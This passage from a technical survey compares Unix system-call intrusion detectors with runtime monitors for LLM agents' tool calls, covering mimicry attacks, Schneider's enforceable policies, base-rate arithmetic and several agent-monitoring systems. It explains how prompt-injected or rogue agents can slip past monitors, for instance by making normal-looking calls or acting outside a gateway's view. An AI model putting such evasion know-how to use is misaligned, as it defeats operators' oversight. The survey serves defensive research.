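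They also needed training data without attacks in it. This was easy for `lpr`, because the print queue attack takes about 1,000 jobs in quick succession and MIT never had more than 200 jobs in a day. If nobody knows what an attack looks like, it may end up in the profile as normal behaviour.

### More elaborate models

A list of sequences is a very crude model of a program, so an obvious next step was to try better statistics. In *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls*, Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter (1999) compared four methods on more data, much of it from live use.

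The baseline was the sliding window method, called STIDE, for sequence time-delay embedding. It now raised an alarm when enough of the last 20 windows were mismatches, because attacks tend to produce mismatches in bursts. A variant, t-STIDE, also counted a stored sequence as a mismatch if it made up less than 0.001% of the training data. RIPPER, a rule-learning program, searched for rules that predict the last call in a window from the earlier ones. The most sophisticated method was a hidden Markov model, which treats the program as moving between unobserved states, each with its own probabilities for the next call and the next state. This method flagged a call if only an improbable step could have produced it.

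The hidden Markov model took about two months to train on the largest data set, while the other methods took a few hours each. The extra time brought little improvement. With thresholds chosen to catch at least 95% of intrusions on average, the hidden Markov model, STIDE and t-STIDE all had an average detection rate of 96.9%, and RIPPER had 95.3%. The only misses were two or three traces of a `login` program with a hidden back door.

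The hidden Markov model was the most accurate on average, but no method was best on every program. Warrender and colleagues found that false positive rates differed more between programs than between methods, by several orders of magnitude. `sendmail`, a large program whose input comes from many people, was among the worst for all four methods, even though it had the biggest training set. Results were also worse on the New Mexico `lpr` data than on MIT's, perhaps because the New Mexico data covered fifteen months in which users and the network changed. Warrender and colleagues concluded that choosing what to observe matters more than how it is analysed.

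This conclusion is plausible, but the comparison between methods is rough. It favours the hidden Markov model, because an odd call counts once against that model but several times against the window methods. Most programs came with only one kind of attack, and the false positive rates have no error estimates. These rates are also per window or per call, and a trace often has around 1,000 calls, so a rate of 0.1% can mean a false alarm in practically every run.

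t-STIDE did clearly worse than the rest, for a reason that applies well beyond Unix. Programs spend most of their calls in loops, such as the read and write pairs that `lpr` repeats for the length of a document. These loops dominate the counts and make perfectly ordinary steps outside them look rare. Rarity alone was therefore a bad sign of an attack.

### Lookahead pairs

The 1996 method had stored something slightly different from full sequences. It recorded which call can follow which at each distance within the window, and Forrest and colleagues called these lookahead pairs. The difference is easy to see with three short, invented training runs:

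```
open, read, close
stat, read, write
open, mmap, write
```

The three-call sequence `open, read, write` is new, so STIDE flags it. The lookahead-pairs method accepts it because `read` has directly followed `open`, `write` has directly followed `read`, and `write` has come two places after `open`, each in a different sequence.

Researchers switched to full sequences after 1998 and largely forgot about the pairs. Inoue and Somayaji (2007), in *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences*, went back and compared the two on the old data. For `named`, a server that translates internet names into addresses, they trained on 21 days of calls and tested on another 12 days:

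| Window length | False alarms a day, lookahead pairs | False alarms a day, full sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.26 | 9.07 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 34.24 |
| 20 | 3.85 | 307.33 |

An administrator could handle one alarm a day but hardly 34. But the gain depends on the program. On the MIT printing data with a window of ten, the pairs gave 2.0 false alarms per 10,000 calls and full sequences gave 2.9. (The 2.9 corrects an error in the paper's table of rates per call, which lists full sequences one row too low, as a comparison with the paper's daily rates for `named` shows.) Inoue and Somayaji suspect that the printing data were too few and too varied for either method to learn well.

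The pairs raise fewer alarms because they accept far more sequences. With the same `named` training data and a window of ten, the full-sequence method accepts about 2,400 sequences, while the pairs accept about 2.7 trillion. This gives an attacker many more accepted sequences to choose from, and the paper acknowledges that it makes the method less sensitive to some attacks. The paper relies on earlier studies for the claim that both methods detect real attacks about equally well at windows of six to ten. Its own comparison measures the benefit of the pairs much better than any loss in detection.

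Learned detectors have since moved from system-call sequences to graphs of how processes and files affect one another. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026) reports that re-evaluations of these systems find that benchmark accuracy overstates how well they work under more realistic conditions. The gap between the scripted and live `lpr` profiles was an early sign of the same problem.

### Specifications computed from source code

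Wagner and Dean (2001), in *Intrusion Detection via Static Analysis*, eliminated training runs. Their analyser reads a program's source code and computes a model of the system-call sequences the code can produce. The monitor raises an alarm if the running program makes a call that doesn't fit the model.

Such a model shouldn't cause false alarms, because it accepts every sequence of calls that the program can produce. It also accepts some that the program can't produce, because it allows both directions at every branch in the code, even if the program never takes one of them in practice. If a run produces a sequence that the model rejects, something other than the program's own code must be making the calls, such as code that an attacker injected through a buffer overflow. This reasoning holds only if the analysis covers everything that runs, including libraries and functions whose addresses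 the program computes at run time.

The models Wagner and Dean considered differ in how many impossible sequences they let through, meaning sequences of system calls the program could never make. For example, a hypothetical program might either open a file, write a line to a log and close the file, or give up root's privileges with `setuid`, write to the log and start another program with `execve`. An attacker would prefer the impossible sequence `open, write, execve`, which starts a program without first giving up root's privileges.

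| Model | What it keeps track of | Accepts the attack if each job has its own code for writing to the log | Accepts the attack if both jobs share a logging function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of calls | Which calls occur in the code | Yes | Yes |
| Digraph | Which call may directly follow which | Yes | Yes |
| Callgraph | The position in the code | No | Yes |
| Abstract stack | The position, and where each function was called from | No | No |

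The digraph accepts the attack because `write` may follow `open` and `execve` may follow `write`. The callgraph model distinguishes the two `write` calls if they are in different places in the code. But if both jobs call the same logging function, the model doesn't record which job made the call, so it allows the function to return to the wrong one, which researchers call an impossible path. The abstract stack model rules out such paths by simulating the program's stack, the list of functions waiting to be resumed.

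The more precise models were slow because the monitor sees only system calls. It often can't tell which branch the program took, so it has to follow every possibility, each with its own stack. Giffin writes in *Efficient Context Sensitive Intrusion Detection* that Wagner and Dean suggested the digraph only because the more precise models were too slow to run. The model that was most attractive in theory was therefore the least usable, but later researchers could work on its speed.

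Giffin's Dyck model follows the program's call stack by recording where functions are called. *Efficient context-sensitive intrusion detection* reports that the model was about ten times more precise than one without a stack and, with a technique to limit its overhead, ran in similar time. *Formalizing Sensitivity in Static Analysis for Intrusion Detection* addresses the cause of this overhead by giving the monitor enough information to follow a single stack. *Korset* (Ben-Cohen and Wool, 2008) brought automatically derived models to Linux to avoid the false positives of learned models and the tedium of writing models by hand.

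A derived model raises no false alarms, but it also can't flag behaviour that is legal but unusual, and making it faster doesn't change that. For example, when a disk fills up, `lpr` runs error-handling code that it rarely uses. A learned profile may flag this, but a derived model never will, because the code is in the program. Hofmeyr and colleagues considered flagging such behaviour an advantage of learning, and objected that Ko's written specifications would miss it too. They assumed that attacks often push a program into legal but abnormal behaviour. A derived model also accepts any attack that keeps to sequences the code could have produced (a mimicry attack).

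### What an agent would have to provide

Forrest and colleagues expected short sequences of system calls to be consistent because a program's code doesn't change and the calls sit at fixed places in it. Hofmeyr and colleagues chose to monitor privileged programs because these do a limited job that stays much the same over time, whereas users do many different things and change their habits. They thought that their simple method might work only because system-call data are so well structured, and that modelling user behaviour might need a probabilistic method.

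A general-purpose agent is closer to a user in this respect, and a change of model, instructions or tools could make an old profile useless. An agent with a narrow job looks more promising, but it has few possible sequences of calls. The customer-service agent from the beginning has three tools, so there are only 27 possible sequences of three calls, compared with 10¹⁷ sequences of ten for `sendmail`. Ordinary work could produce many of those 27 within days. Once the profile includes a single harmless run that skipped the summary, such as the one about opening hours, it will also accept the run in which the agent followed the planted instruction and skipped the summary.

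The signal may also be weaker for agents. The attacks on Unix programs mostly produced dozens or hundreds of unfamiliar sequences, and STIDE's count over the last 20 windows relies on such bursts, but a subverted agent can do its damage with one email. More tools would make the sequences more distinctive, and an agent that follows a strict routine might well have a usable profile. Experiments are needed to show whether real agents are regular enough, and researchers have since run STIDE on some.

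Code analysis fails for a more basic reason. The code of an agent's loop permits any tool after any other, so the derived model would be the set of calls, the weakest model in the table above. It would still never raise a false alarm, but only because it would accept everything the agent could do with its tools. Faster or more precise analysis wouldn't help, because a prompt injection doesn't make the program depart from its code.

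Derived specifications could also be useful for the ordinary code around the model, including the agent's tools. Some developers write the order of steps into code and let the model fill in only the details, and an analyser could recover that order. A specification derived from the support agent's `send_email` tool could reveal that an attacker had injected code into the tool, but it would not detect the tool sending a normal email to the wrong person.

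## Theory: attacks that stay within the specification, and the arithmetic of false alarms

Learned profiles of Unix programs raise false alarms because they accept too little, and models derived from code miss attacks because they accept too much. Three sets make this trade-off easier to reason about. Let *L* be everything the system legitimately does, *A* everything the monitor accepts and *H* everything that does harm. The monitor raises an alarm at whatever lies outside *A*, so

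missed attacks = *A* ∩ *H*

false alarms = *L* \ *A*

The first line is the harmful behaviour that the monitor accepts, and the second is the legitimate behaviour that it rejects. A perfect monitor would accept all of *L* and none of *H*.

Inoue and Somayaji's *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?* (2006) uses a model of this kind to compare host detectors. In the model, every possible state of a machine, down to the contents of its memory, is either safe or unsafe. A real monitor records only a few features, such as the names of the last ten system calls, so many different states produce the same record and must get the same verdict. If some of those states are safe and others are not, the monitor will be wrong about one group or the other.

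Suppose a customer-service agent sends 1,000 emails, using the same tools in the same order each time, and two of the emails carry private data to a stranger. A monitor that records only tool names and their order can accept all 1,000 and miss two attacks, or flag all 1,000 and raise 998 false alarms. Better statistics won't help, because nothing in the record separates the two bad emails from the rest. The monitor has to record more, such as the recipient. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) consider attacks on an agent's own stored memory and settings, and write the condition that an attack looks the same to the monitor as a legitimate operation as π(*a*) = π(*ℓ*), where *a* is the attacker's operation, *ℓ* is the legitimate one and π is what the monitor receives about each.

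The model also explains why attackers found derived models harder to evade in practice than learned profiles. If the two used the same features, the derived model would accept everything in the profile and more, so it should miss at least as many attacks. Inoue and Somayaji's explanation is that the derived models used more features, such as the call stack, and so could distinguish behaviour that the profiles treated as the same.

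### Mimicry attacks

A mimicry attack is one that stays within the set *A*, so whether an attack counts as mimicry depends on the monitor. An attack that looks normal in a list of call names may look very odd once the monitor also records arguments. Wagner and Dean had already raised the possibility of mimicry when discussing the impossible paths in their models. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) developed the idea into a theory and showed by experiment that an attacker could evade one published detector this way.

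Much of the later research on host detectors added features to shrink the overlap between *A* and *H*. Inoue and Somayaji think this was partly a mistake. A learned profile with more features has more combinations to learn, so it needs more training and tends to raise more false alarms. Derived models avoid this problem but miss attacks that use only the program's own code. Inoue and Somayaji re-examined the successful attacks in Forrest and colleagues' first paper and judged that only one, a buffer overflow, could reasonably have been turned into a mimicry attack. The others exploited coding errors and dangerous features already in the programs. A derived model would have accepted all of those and could reasonably have been expected to detect only the buffer overflow.

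They also point out that attackers can get around virus scanners and firewalls, and that people use both anyway because they stop a lot of attacks at little cost. In their view, the need for training and the false alarms kept anomaly detectors out of ordinary use.

This is a good argument about trade-offs, but it rests on a few attacks from the 1990s, and Inoue and Somayaji concede that published false positive rates are hard to compare. It also assumes that mimicry is difficult. On a Unix host it usually is, because the attacker has to make the effects of an exploited bug resemble normal operation. A subverted agent still formats its calls as usual, so they may look normal without any effort from the attacker. Mimicry is therefore probably a much more common problem for agents than for Unix programs.

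### Checking arguments as well as order

The most direct defense against mimicry is to examine the calls' arguments. Mutz, Valeur and colleagues (2006), in *Anomalous System Call Detection*, built a detector that ignores the order of system calls and compares each call's arguments with those the same program normally passes to it, so an attacker gains nothing by arranging calls in a normal-looking order.

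Four small models each judge one feature. One of them learns the length of text arguments such as file names. During training it records the mean length μ and the variance σ², and afterwards it gives a string of length *l* > μ the score

*p*(*l*) = σ² / (*l* − μ)²

This comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any quantity can stray far from its mean, whatever its distribution. If file names average 20 characters with a variance of 25, a name of 40 characters scores 25/400, or about 0.06, and one of 300 characters scores about 0.0003. Exploit code often appears in arguments as long strings of odd characters, so even this simple test is useful. A second model learns how unevenly characters are distributed, a third learns the structure of strings (slash, letters, slash, letters), and a fourth checks whether an argument comes from a small fixed set of values. A Bayesian network,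 a diagram of how probabilities depend on one another, combines the four scores. For example, it gives the character model less weight on short strings, where character counts mean little. The detector raises an alarm if the combined probability that a call is anomalous exceeds 50%.

Mutz and colleagues compared it with four detectors based on system-call sequences or counts, using Lincoln Laboratory's 1999 data:

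| Detector | Attacks missed, of 25 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Call sequences (Forrest's method) | 3 | 208 |
| Unordered sets of recent calls | 3 | 116 |
| Nearest neighbours | 2 | 179 |
| Clusters | 12 | 158 |
| Arguments | 0 | 39 |

The argument detector is clearly the best here, but this was a favourable test. All 25 attacks were buffer overflows in four small programs. Such attacks put the kind of strange text into arguments that the models are designed to detect. (Bowen and colleagues counted only nine overflow attacks in the same evaluation, so the two teams seem to have counted differently.) The 39 false alarms all came from the mail, FTP and telnet servers and none from the four attacked programs, so the experiment doesn't show how well the detector separates attacks from normal use on a busy server. Mutz and colleagues also left out policy violations, in which someone gets secret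 information through a badly configured system, because the calls in those attacks are normal.

In another experiment, Mutz and colleagues ran three real exploits on a test server, and the detector flagged all of them. One was the exploit that Wagner and Soto had started from. Mutz and colleagues argue that rearranging its calls wouldn't have hidden it, since the detector evaluates each call separately. This seems right, although they didn't run the disguised version.

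They also installed the detector on their research group's mail server. After two days of training, it raised 15 false alarms in five days, out of 496,255 system calls. An administrator could manage three alarms a day but would have trouble taking them seriously. If a real break-in happened once a year and the detector caught it, about one alarm in 1,100 would be real.

Mutz and colleagues acknowledge that their detector still misses attacks whose arguments also look normal. They suggest running it alongside one that checks sequences, so that an attacker has to evade both.

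The idea of checking arguments carries over to agents better than the particular models do. An outsider's email address has an ordinary length and ordinary characters, and so does a paragraph that contains a customer's phone number. The check against a fixed set of values could work well for an agent that writes only to a few known colleagues, but it would do badly for one that answers new customers all day.

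### What a monitor can enforce from the run so far

Even a monitor with a complete record of the run so far has no record of what comes next, and this limits the rules it can enforce. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out the limit for monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a rule.

Such a monitor judges one run at a time. If the run so far is unacceptable, it has to stop the program there, even if later steps would have put things right, because the program might end before taking them. And if a run is going to be rejected, the rejection has to come after a finite number of steps. Schneider shows that policies meeting these conditions are what computer scientists call safety properties. Write σ for a run, σ[..*i*] for its first *i* steps, τ for any continuation and Γ for the set of permitted runs. Then Γ is a safety property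 if

σ ∉ Γ ⇒ ∃*i* ∀τ : σ[..*i*] τ ∉ Γ

Every forbidden run reaches a point after which no further action can make it acceptable. For an agent that must never email an address outside the company, that point is the first such email.

Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. A two-state automaton can enforce it. The automaton starts in a state that permits everything. When the program reads a file, the automaton moves permanently to a second state, which permits everything except sending. If the program then tries to send, the automaton has no move available, so the monitor stops the program. An operator could apply the same rule to an agent's tool calls with a few lines of code.

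Access control is a safety property because every forbidden run contains a forbidden operation. A guarantee that every user will eventually get access to some resource is not a safety property, because no finite run can break it. However long a user has waited, access might still come. Adding a limit on the waiting time makes the guarantee a safety property, but Schneider notes that a monitor still can't enforce a limit measured in seconds, since time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program.

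Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this analysis to agents and gives a similar example, a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. A monitor that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce this rule. A monitor that must permit or refuse each payment immediately can't, because the payment is irreversible and the confirmation can only come later. An operator could instead use a weaker rule that is a safety property, such as allowing no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed.

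Information flow is even harder to monitor. Whether an agent's email reveals a customer's account balance depends on whether the email would have been different if the balance had been different. A record of a single run can't show this, because it depends on runs that didn't happen. Schneider notes that monitors said to control information flow actually enforce a stricter rule that implies the intended one. The rule against sending after reading is an example, and it also forbids many harmless messages. In the three-set picture, the monitor removes the dangerous part of *A* but also much of *L*.

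In practice, an agent monitor must be able to stop the action, which an application can't do with tools that run on the model provider's servers. The monitor also needs complete input. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways of sending a message, some of them obscure, and that the rule works only if its author has found them all. *guardscope* (2026), a study of where such controls sit in agent systems, describes the same weakness. A gateway in front of the agent's software receives the full details of every tool request that passes through it. But that software can also start tool servers directly on the same machine, and code that the agent runs can open its own network connections. These actions may never reach the gateway.

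Schneider's result also assumes that the monitor can tell whether a step breaks the rule. Ray isolates this assumption using three policies for an assistant that sends email and transfers money. The assistant must not transfer more than a fixed sum to one recipient in a day, must send nothing after the user revokes its access, and must never email personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list. Software can check the first two exactly, with a running total and a flag. For the third, a person or program must judge whether a paragraph contains personal data, and will sometimes be wrong. Ray proves that a monitor working before each call can enforce exactly those safety properties whose acceptable runs it can recognise, provided that it gets correct answers to questions such as whether a paragraph contains personal data. The theory therefore gives much stronger assurance about spending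 limits and revoked access than about the content of emails.

### Broad tools and the source of an instruction

How much a monitor accepts depends heavily on the tools it watches. A narrow tool such as `read_ticket` can do only one thing. A shell tool, which runs any command the agent writes, might declare a single text argument. Every possible command fits that declaration, so a check against it passes anything the agent's account can do on the machine, including harmful actions. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a comparison of tool interfaces for office agents, notes that a shell permits arbitrary code, while a curated catalogue exposes only functions that the operator has authorised.

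The operator can add rules about the text of commands, but the text is a poor guide to their effects. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tether* that a command which runs a script can read files and contact other machines in ways that are difficult to predict. A command that uploads a file can also be harmless at one step and harmful later, because the file has changed. Their monitor therefore runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records the system calls it makes, and keeps the results only if they comply with the policy. It also attaches labels such as "sensitive" to files and passes the labels on when data moves.

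System calls don't show exactly which data went where. If a script reads one file and then writes another, the monitor applies Schneider's stricter rule and treats the contents as possibly moved, even if the two were unrelated. In tests on two coding-agent benchmarks, the monitor blocked every attack that Sistla and colleagues counted as in scope, and wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless runs in one benchmark and 5.0% in the other.

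Those results are good, but they have a limited scope. Sistla and colleagues exclude actions that reach software the monitor doesn't trace, such as databases. The monitor can only block those actions outright. They also exclude what they call purely semantic attacks, which break no rule about files, networks or the flow of data. A hypothetical example is an agent that puts a false figure in a report it was asked to write. Sistla and colleagues say that no formal monitor could prevent such attacks without making the agent less useful, as we would expect from the reasoning about overlapping sets.

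Agents add a difficulty that Unix monitors met less often. Two calls can be identical in every respect, including their effects on the machine, and differ only in whose instruction the agent was following. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give the example of deleting a file, which is routine cleaning if the user asked for it and sabotage if a web page did. They conclude that security is a relation between an action and its context, and they name four things to check:

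- whether the agent is pursuing a goal that the user authorised;
- whether this particular action serves that goal;
- whether the instructions behind it came from an authenticated source;
- whether the resulting flow of information respects everyone's permissions.

A tool call contains almost none of this. To check it, a monitor would have to determine which texts in the agent's context led to the call, where they came from and what the user wanted. Siu and colleagues assign these questions to an oracle, an ideal device that always answers correctly, and acknowledge that perfect oracles may not exist.

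Ray isolated the effect of an instruction's source in a small experiment. He took 123 calls from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, and made two versions of each case that differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. Judges were scored on how often they rated the unauthorised version, where the instruction came from the tool's output, as riskier. A judge that sees only the call must score 50%, because the call is the same in both versions. Three language models that also saw the source scored 50%, 56% and 97%, from smallest to largest.

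A judge that sees only the call scores 50% by construction. The 97% is the more interesting result, because it suggests that a fairly small model can use the source if somebody labels it correctly. Labelling is the hard part in a real run, since an agent may combine a user's request with a dozen documents before it acts.

Even a correct label would not settle every case. The customer-service agent is supposed to act on what customers write in tickets, so a rule to ignore every instruction in a ticket would stop it from doing its job. A request to send the case history to a new address comes through the proper channel whether the customer or a thief wrote it. If the agent itself is misbehaving, the source may not help at all, because every text in the context may come from the legitimate user. Only the checks on the agent's goal and on whether the action serves that goal could then reveal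 the problem.

### The base-rate argument

Even if a monitor separates harmful calls from harmless ones very well, most of its alarms may be false because attacks are rare. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about host and network detectors, starting from a well-known medical example. Suppose a test for a disease is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives among the many healthy people far outnumber true positives among the few sick ones.

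Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Let *M* mean that a call is malicious and *F* that the monitor flags it. Then the probability that a flagged call is malicious is

P(*M* | *F*) = P(*F* | *M*) P(*M*) / [P(*F* | *M*) P(*M*) + P(*F* | not *M*) P(not *M*)]

Here P(*F* | *M*) is the detection rate, P(*F* | not *M*) is the false positive rate per call, and P(*M*) is the base rate, the share of all calls that are malicious.

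Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls a day, ten of them malicious, and its monitor detects 99% of malicious calls and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The monitor raises 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 true alarms a day and 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000 false ones. About 1% of the alarms (9.9 / 1,009.9) are real, so whoever reads them has to go through about a hundred to find one attack.

A better detection rate barely changes this. With perfect detection there would be ten true alarms instead of 9.9, and the share would still be about 1%. Only a lower false positive rate makes much difference:

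| Harmless calls flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 91% |

Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here. The monitor in the example classifies 99.9% of calls correctly, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would classify 99.999% correctly.

Axelsson's own scenario was a small office network that produced a million audit records a day. He grouped these into 100,000 events and assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting one event. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 events for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false positive rate but a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the share falls to 58%. With perfect detection but one false alarm per 1,000 events, it is about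 2%.

Axelsson then compared this requirement with published results. The older anomaly detectors raised false alarms at ten or more times the rate he considered tolerable. Two of the methods in Warrender and colleagues' comparison, the hidden Markov model and RIPPER, came close to the requirement, as did the best system in an early DARPA evaluation. When a study gave several figures, Axelsson had used the most favorable one, and he doubted that the simulated traffic in the DARPA data was varied enough to reveal false alarms.

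How many false alarms people will put up with is a separate question. In 2000 Axelsson found no experiments on it for intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations and factories. These suggested that most people would stop trusting a system well before half of its alarms were false. (Reports from companies that run agents now offer some evidence on this.)

The base rate is the least certain number in all these calculations. Axelsson calls his own figures subjective, and the ten malicious calls a day in the example above are also an assumption. With 1,000 malicious calls a day, half of the same monitor's alarms would be real. Research on agents has often assumed much higher rates than Axelsson did. In the test set of *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rogue agents, 8.1% of runs are rogue. At that rate, if a language model judge detects 95.4% of rogue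 runs and flags 5.6% of harmless ones, 60% of its alarms are real. For a pattern-based monitor that flags 78% of harmless runs, only 9% are real.

*StepShield* calls 8.1% realistic, but that seems high for a company whose agents do routine work. If one run in 1,000 were rogue, fewer than 2% of the same judge's alarms would be correct. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical actions before they happen, also assumes about 8%. It bases this figure on the share of user requests that are malicious, but acknowledges that this differs from the share of runs in which a model behaves badly.

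The base-rate argument concerns how strongly an alarm indicates an attack. A rule can still be worth enforcing even if nearly every call that breaks it is an honest mistake. A spending limit, for example, prevents large thefts even if most people who reach it aren't trying to steal. The argument also matters less when a false alarm causes little trouble, as when the monitor refuses a badly formed call and the agent corrects it a second later.

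Checking alarms with a second, slower monitor can also help. Suppose it confirms 99% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones among the company's 1,010 daily alarms. About ten true and ten false alarms remain, so the share that are real rises from 1% to about 50%. But this calculation assumes that the two monitors' mistakes are unrelated. If both rely on the same unusual feature, such as a new recipient, the slower one will tend to confirm the faster one's errors.

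### From calls to whole tasks

An agent's user cares less about single calls than about whether the task gets done. If a monitor flags a share *f* of harmless calls, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task of *n* calls is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With *f* = 1% and *n* = 20, this gives the 18% calculated earlier. A monitor that stops the agent at every alarm would therefore interrupt nearly one harmless task in five, even though it is right about 99% of harmless calls. Longer tasks make matters worse:

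| Calls in the task | Tasks interrupted at 1% per call | Tasks interrupted at 0.1% per call |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

To interrupt no more than 1% of 20-call tasks, the monitor could flag only about 0.05% of harmless calls.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If a task needs an unusual tool, the monitor may flag every call to it, so false alarms cluster in a few tasks. At one extreme, the monitor flags every call in 1% of tasks and none in the rest, so only 1% of tasks are interrupted. At the other extreme, no task contains more than one false alarm, and 20% are interrupted. The 18% figure for independent errors is therefore close to the worst case for that per-call rate, and a tester has to count interrupted runs to find the true figure.

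*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) shows how much false-alarm rates can differ when counted per call and per run. It tests a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, on calls in which an agent may leak information. At one threshold, the probe catches 82% of leaking calls and flags 5.5% of calls in runs where the agent refuses to leak anything. About 24% of the flagged calls are real leaks, which may be good enough for a person who reviews single calls. But the median refusing run has 23 scored calls. If errors were independent, 73% of runs that long would contain a false alarm, far too many for the threshold to be used to shut agents down. A much stricter threshold flags only 0.1% of calls in refusing runs, or about 2% of 23-call runs on the same assumption, but it catches just 21% of leaking calls.

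One remedy is to set the threshold for whole runs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the risk of a false alarm as the probability that the monitor raises an alarm at any step of a safe sequence, so the operator's limit on that risk already accounts for how the chance of a false alarm accumulates over the steps.

Missed attacks also add up, and whether repeated calls help the attacker or the defender depends on the attack. An attacker who needs only one successful call gains from repeated attempts. Ray gives the same formula for this case, by which a monitor that misses 1% of harmful calls will let at least one through in 18% of runs with 20 independent attempts. The defender gains when an attack needs several suspicious calls. A monitor that has only a 50% chance of catching each of five such calls will raise at least one alarm 97% of the time, again if its errors are independent.

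All of these formulas assume that the agent's calls are fixed in advance. This stops being true once a monitor blocks calls, because an agent whose call fails will usually try something else. Ray proves that two agents can behave identically without a monitor and receive identical scores from one, yet differ in how safe they are once it starts blocking. For example, one might give up after a refusal while the other might propose a new harmful call.

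Ray also ran an agent on 949 AgentDojo cases with and without a monitor. A strict monitor cut the attack success rate from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of all calls and reduced task completion from 25% to 18%. A more lenient monitor blocked 12% of calls and left task completion at 24%, but its attack success rate of 3.2% was not reliably lower than the rate without a monitor. In a separate comparison of 389 cases, the lenient monitor stopped 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only when it was present. Ray takes those 22 as proof that blocking changes what the agent does next. Some could also be due to chance, since an agent may act differently when it repeats a task. Repeated runs without the monitor would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

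## Tests of declared contracts and policies for agent tools

Some researchers test a monitor with a live agent, which can retry, try another approach or give up when the monitor refuses a call. Others replay calls from a benchmark or write the calls themselves. Tests without a live agent show which calls a monitor blocks, but not whether an agent would still finish its task. The monitors differ in what they compare a call with: a contract for the tool, the operator's rules, a policy for the current task, or a record of where the call's arguments came from.

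### Checking a call against the tool's contract

A contract is closest to the tool's own declaration. *ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) describes a gate for tools built on web services that have an OpenAPI file, a standard machine-readable description of what a service accepts. The operator approves the file and writes a contract for the tool. The contract includes a fingerprint of the file, which no longer matches if anyone edits the file. The gate runs ten checks on each call, and the most severe failure determines whether it allows the call, warns, holds it for review or blocks it.

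| Check | The call fails if… | Faulty cases in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | no contract exists for it | 0 |
| Version | it uses a version that the contract doesn't accept | 3 |
| Tool binding | it names a different tool from the contract | 6 |
| Scope | it lacks a required permission | 4 |
| Input schema | its arguments break the schema | 8 |
| Provenance | the OpenAPI file didn't match its fingerprint at startup | 0 |
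| Side effects | it reports stronger effects than the contract permits | 3 |
| Confirmation | the contract requires confirmation and the call reports none | 5 |
| Payload | it is too large | 3 |
| Audit class | it reports a less sensitive class than the contract sets | 3 |

Gupta wrote 45 test cases, 35 faulty and ten harmless. The full gate flagged every faulty case and allowed every harmless one. Schema checking alone flagged only eight. Most of the gate's advantage therefore came from facts the operator had added, such as accepted versions and required permissions.

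The score of 35 out of 35 measures how well the checks cover the chosen cases. Each faulty case breaks a rule the gate already contains, and the gate always applies its rules the same way, so a miss would have meant a programming error. When Gupta switched off the version check, the gate missed exactly the three version cases. Switching off the provenance check changed nothing, because no case tested it. The ten harmless cases also give little evidence about false positives, because a gate that wrongly blocked a quarter of harmless calls would still have about a 6% chance of passing ten random ones in a row. Gupta makes no claim about real workloads and didn't test the gate with a live agent.

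Several checks also depend on the request's own description of the call. If the request omits its side effects, the gate skips that check, and a flag marking the call as confirmed doesn't prove that anybody confirmed it. Trusted software has to supply these values, because a subverted agent could supply whatever values pass the checks.

Like other checks against declarations, the gate can't detect when a tool's behavior differs from what it declares. If a new release of an order-lookup service also changes customer records, but the tool keeps its name, schema and read-only label, every call still passes. The fingerprint doesn't catch the change because it covers the description file, not the running service. The gate also computes the fingerprint only at startup. When Gupta edited a file while the gate was running, the gate's decisions stayed the same until the next restart.

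*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap by checking results. In its example, an agent marks an invoice as paid, and code inside the database automatically adds a notification that nobody approved. The call itself was approved and returns success. The paper's system, EffectMatch, requires the application to list in advance the changes to stored data that it approves. EffectMatch then makes the changes provisionally and keeps them only if they match that list. In the example, the notification isn't on the list, so EffectMatch undoes both it and the invoice update.

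In tests on 206 public business tasks, EffectMatch kept the results of every clean run and prevented every incorrect change the researchers introduced. But it can only check changes it can observe. If a remote payment service accepts a request but its reply gets lost, EffectMatch can only record the outcome as unknown and stop dependent work. The application also needs to have the correct result in advance, which is much easier for an invoice than for an open-ended task.

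### Rules that the operator writes

Operators can also write rules of their own, much as Sekar and Uppuluri did for Unix programs by pairing a pattern of system calls with a reaction. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, give agents a similar language. Their introductory example concerns bank transfers:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
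end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, in this case the moment before a transfer. The check is a list of predicates, which are small functions that return true or false. The exclamation mark means "not". If every predicate holds, the monitor carries out the enforcement, which can be to stop the agent, ask the user, run a preset action, or have the language model reconsider its plan. This rule interrupts transfers only if the recipient isn't a verified family member.

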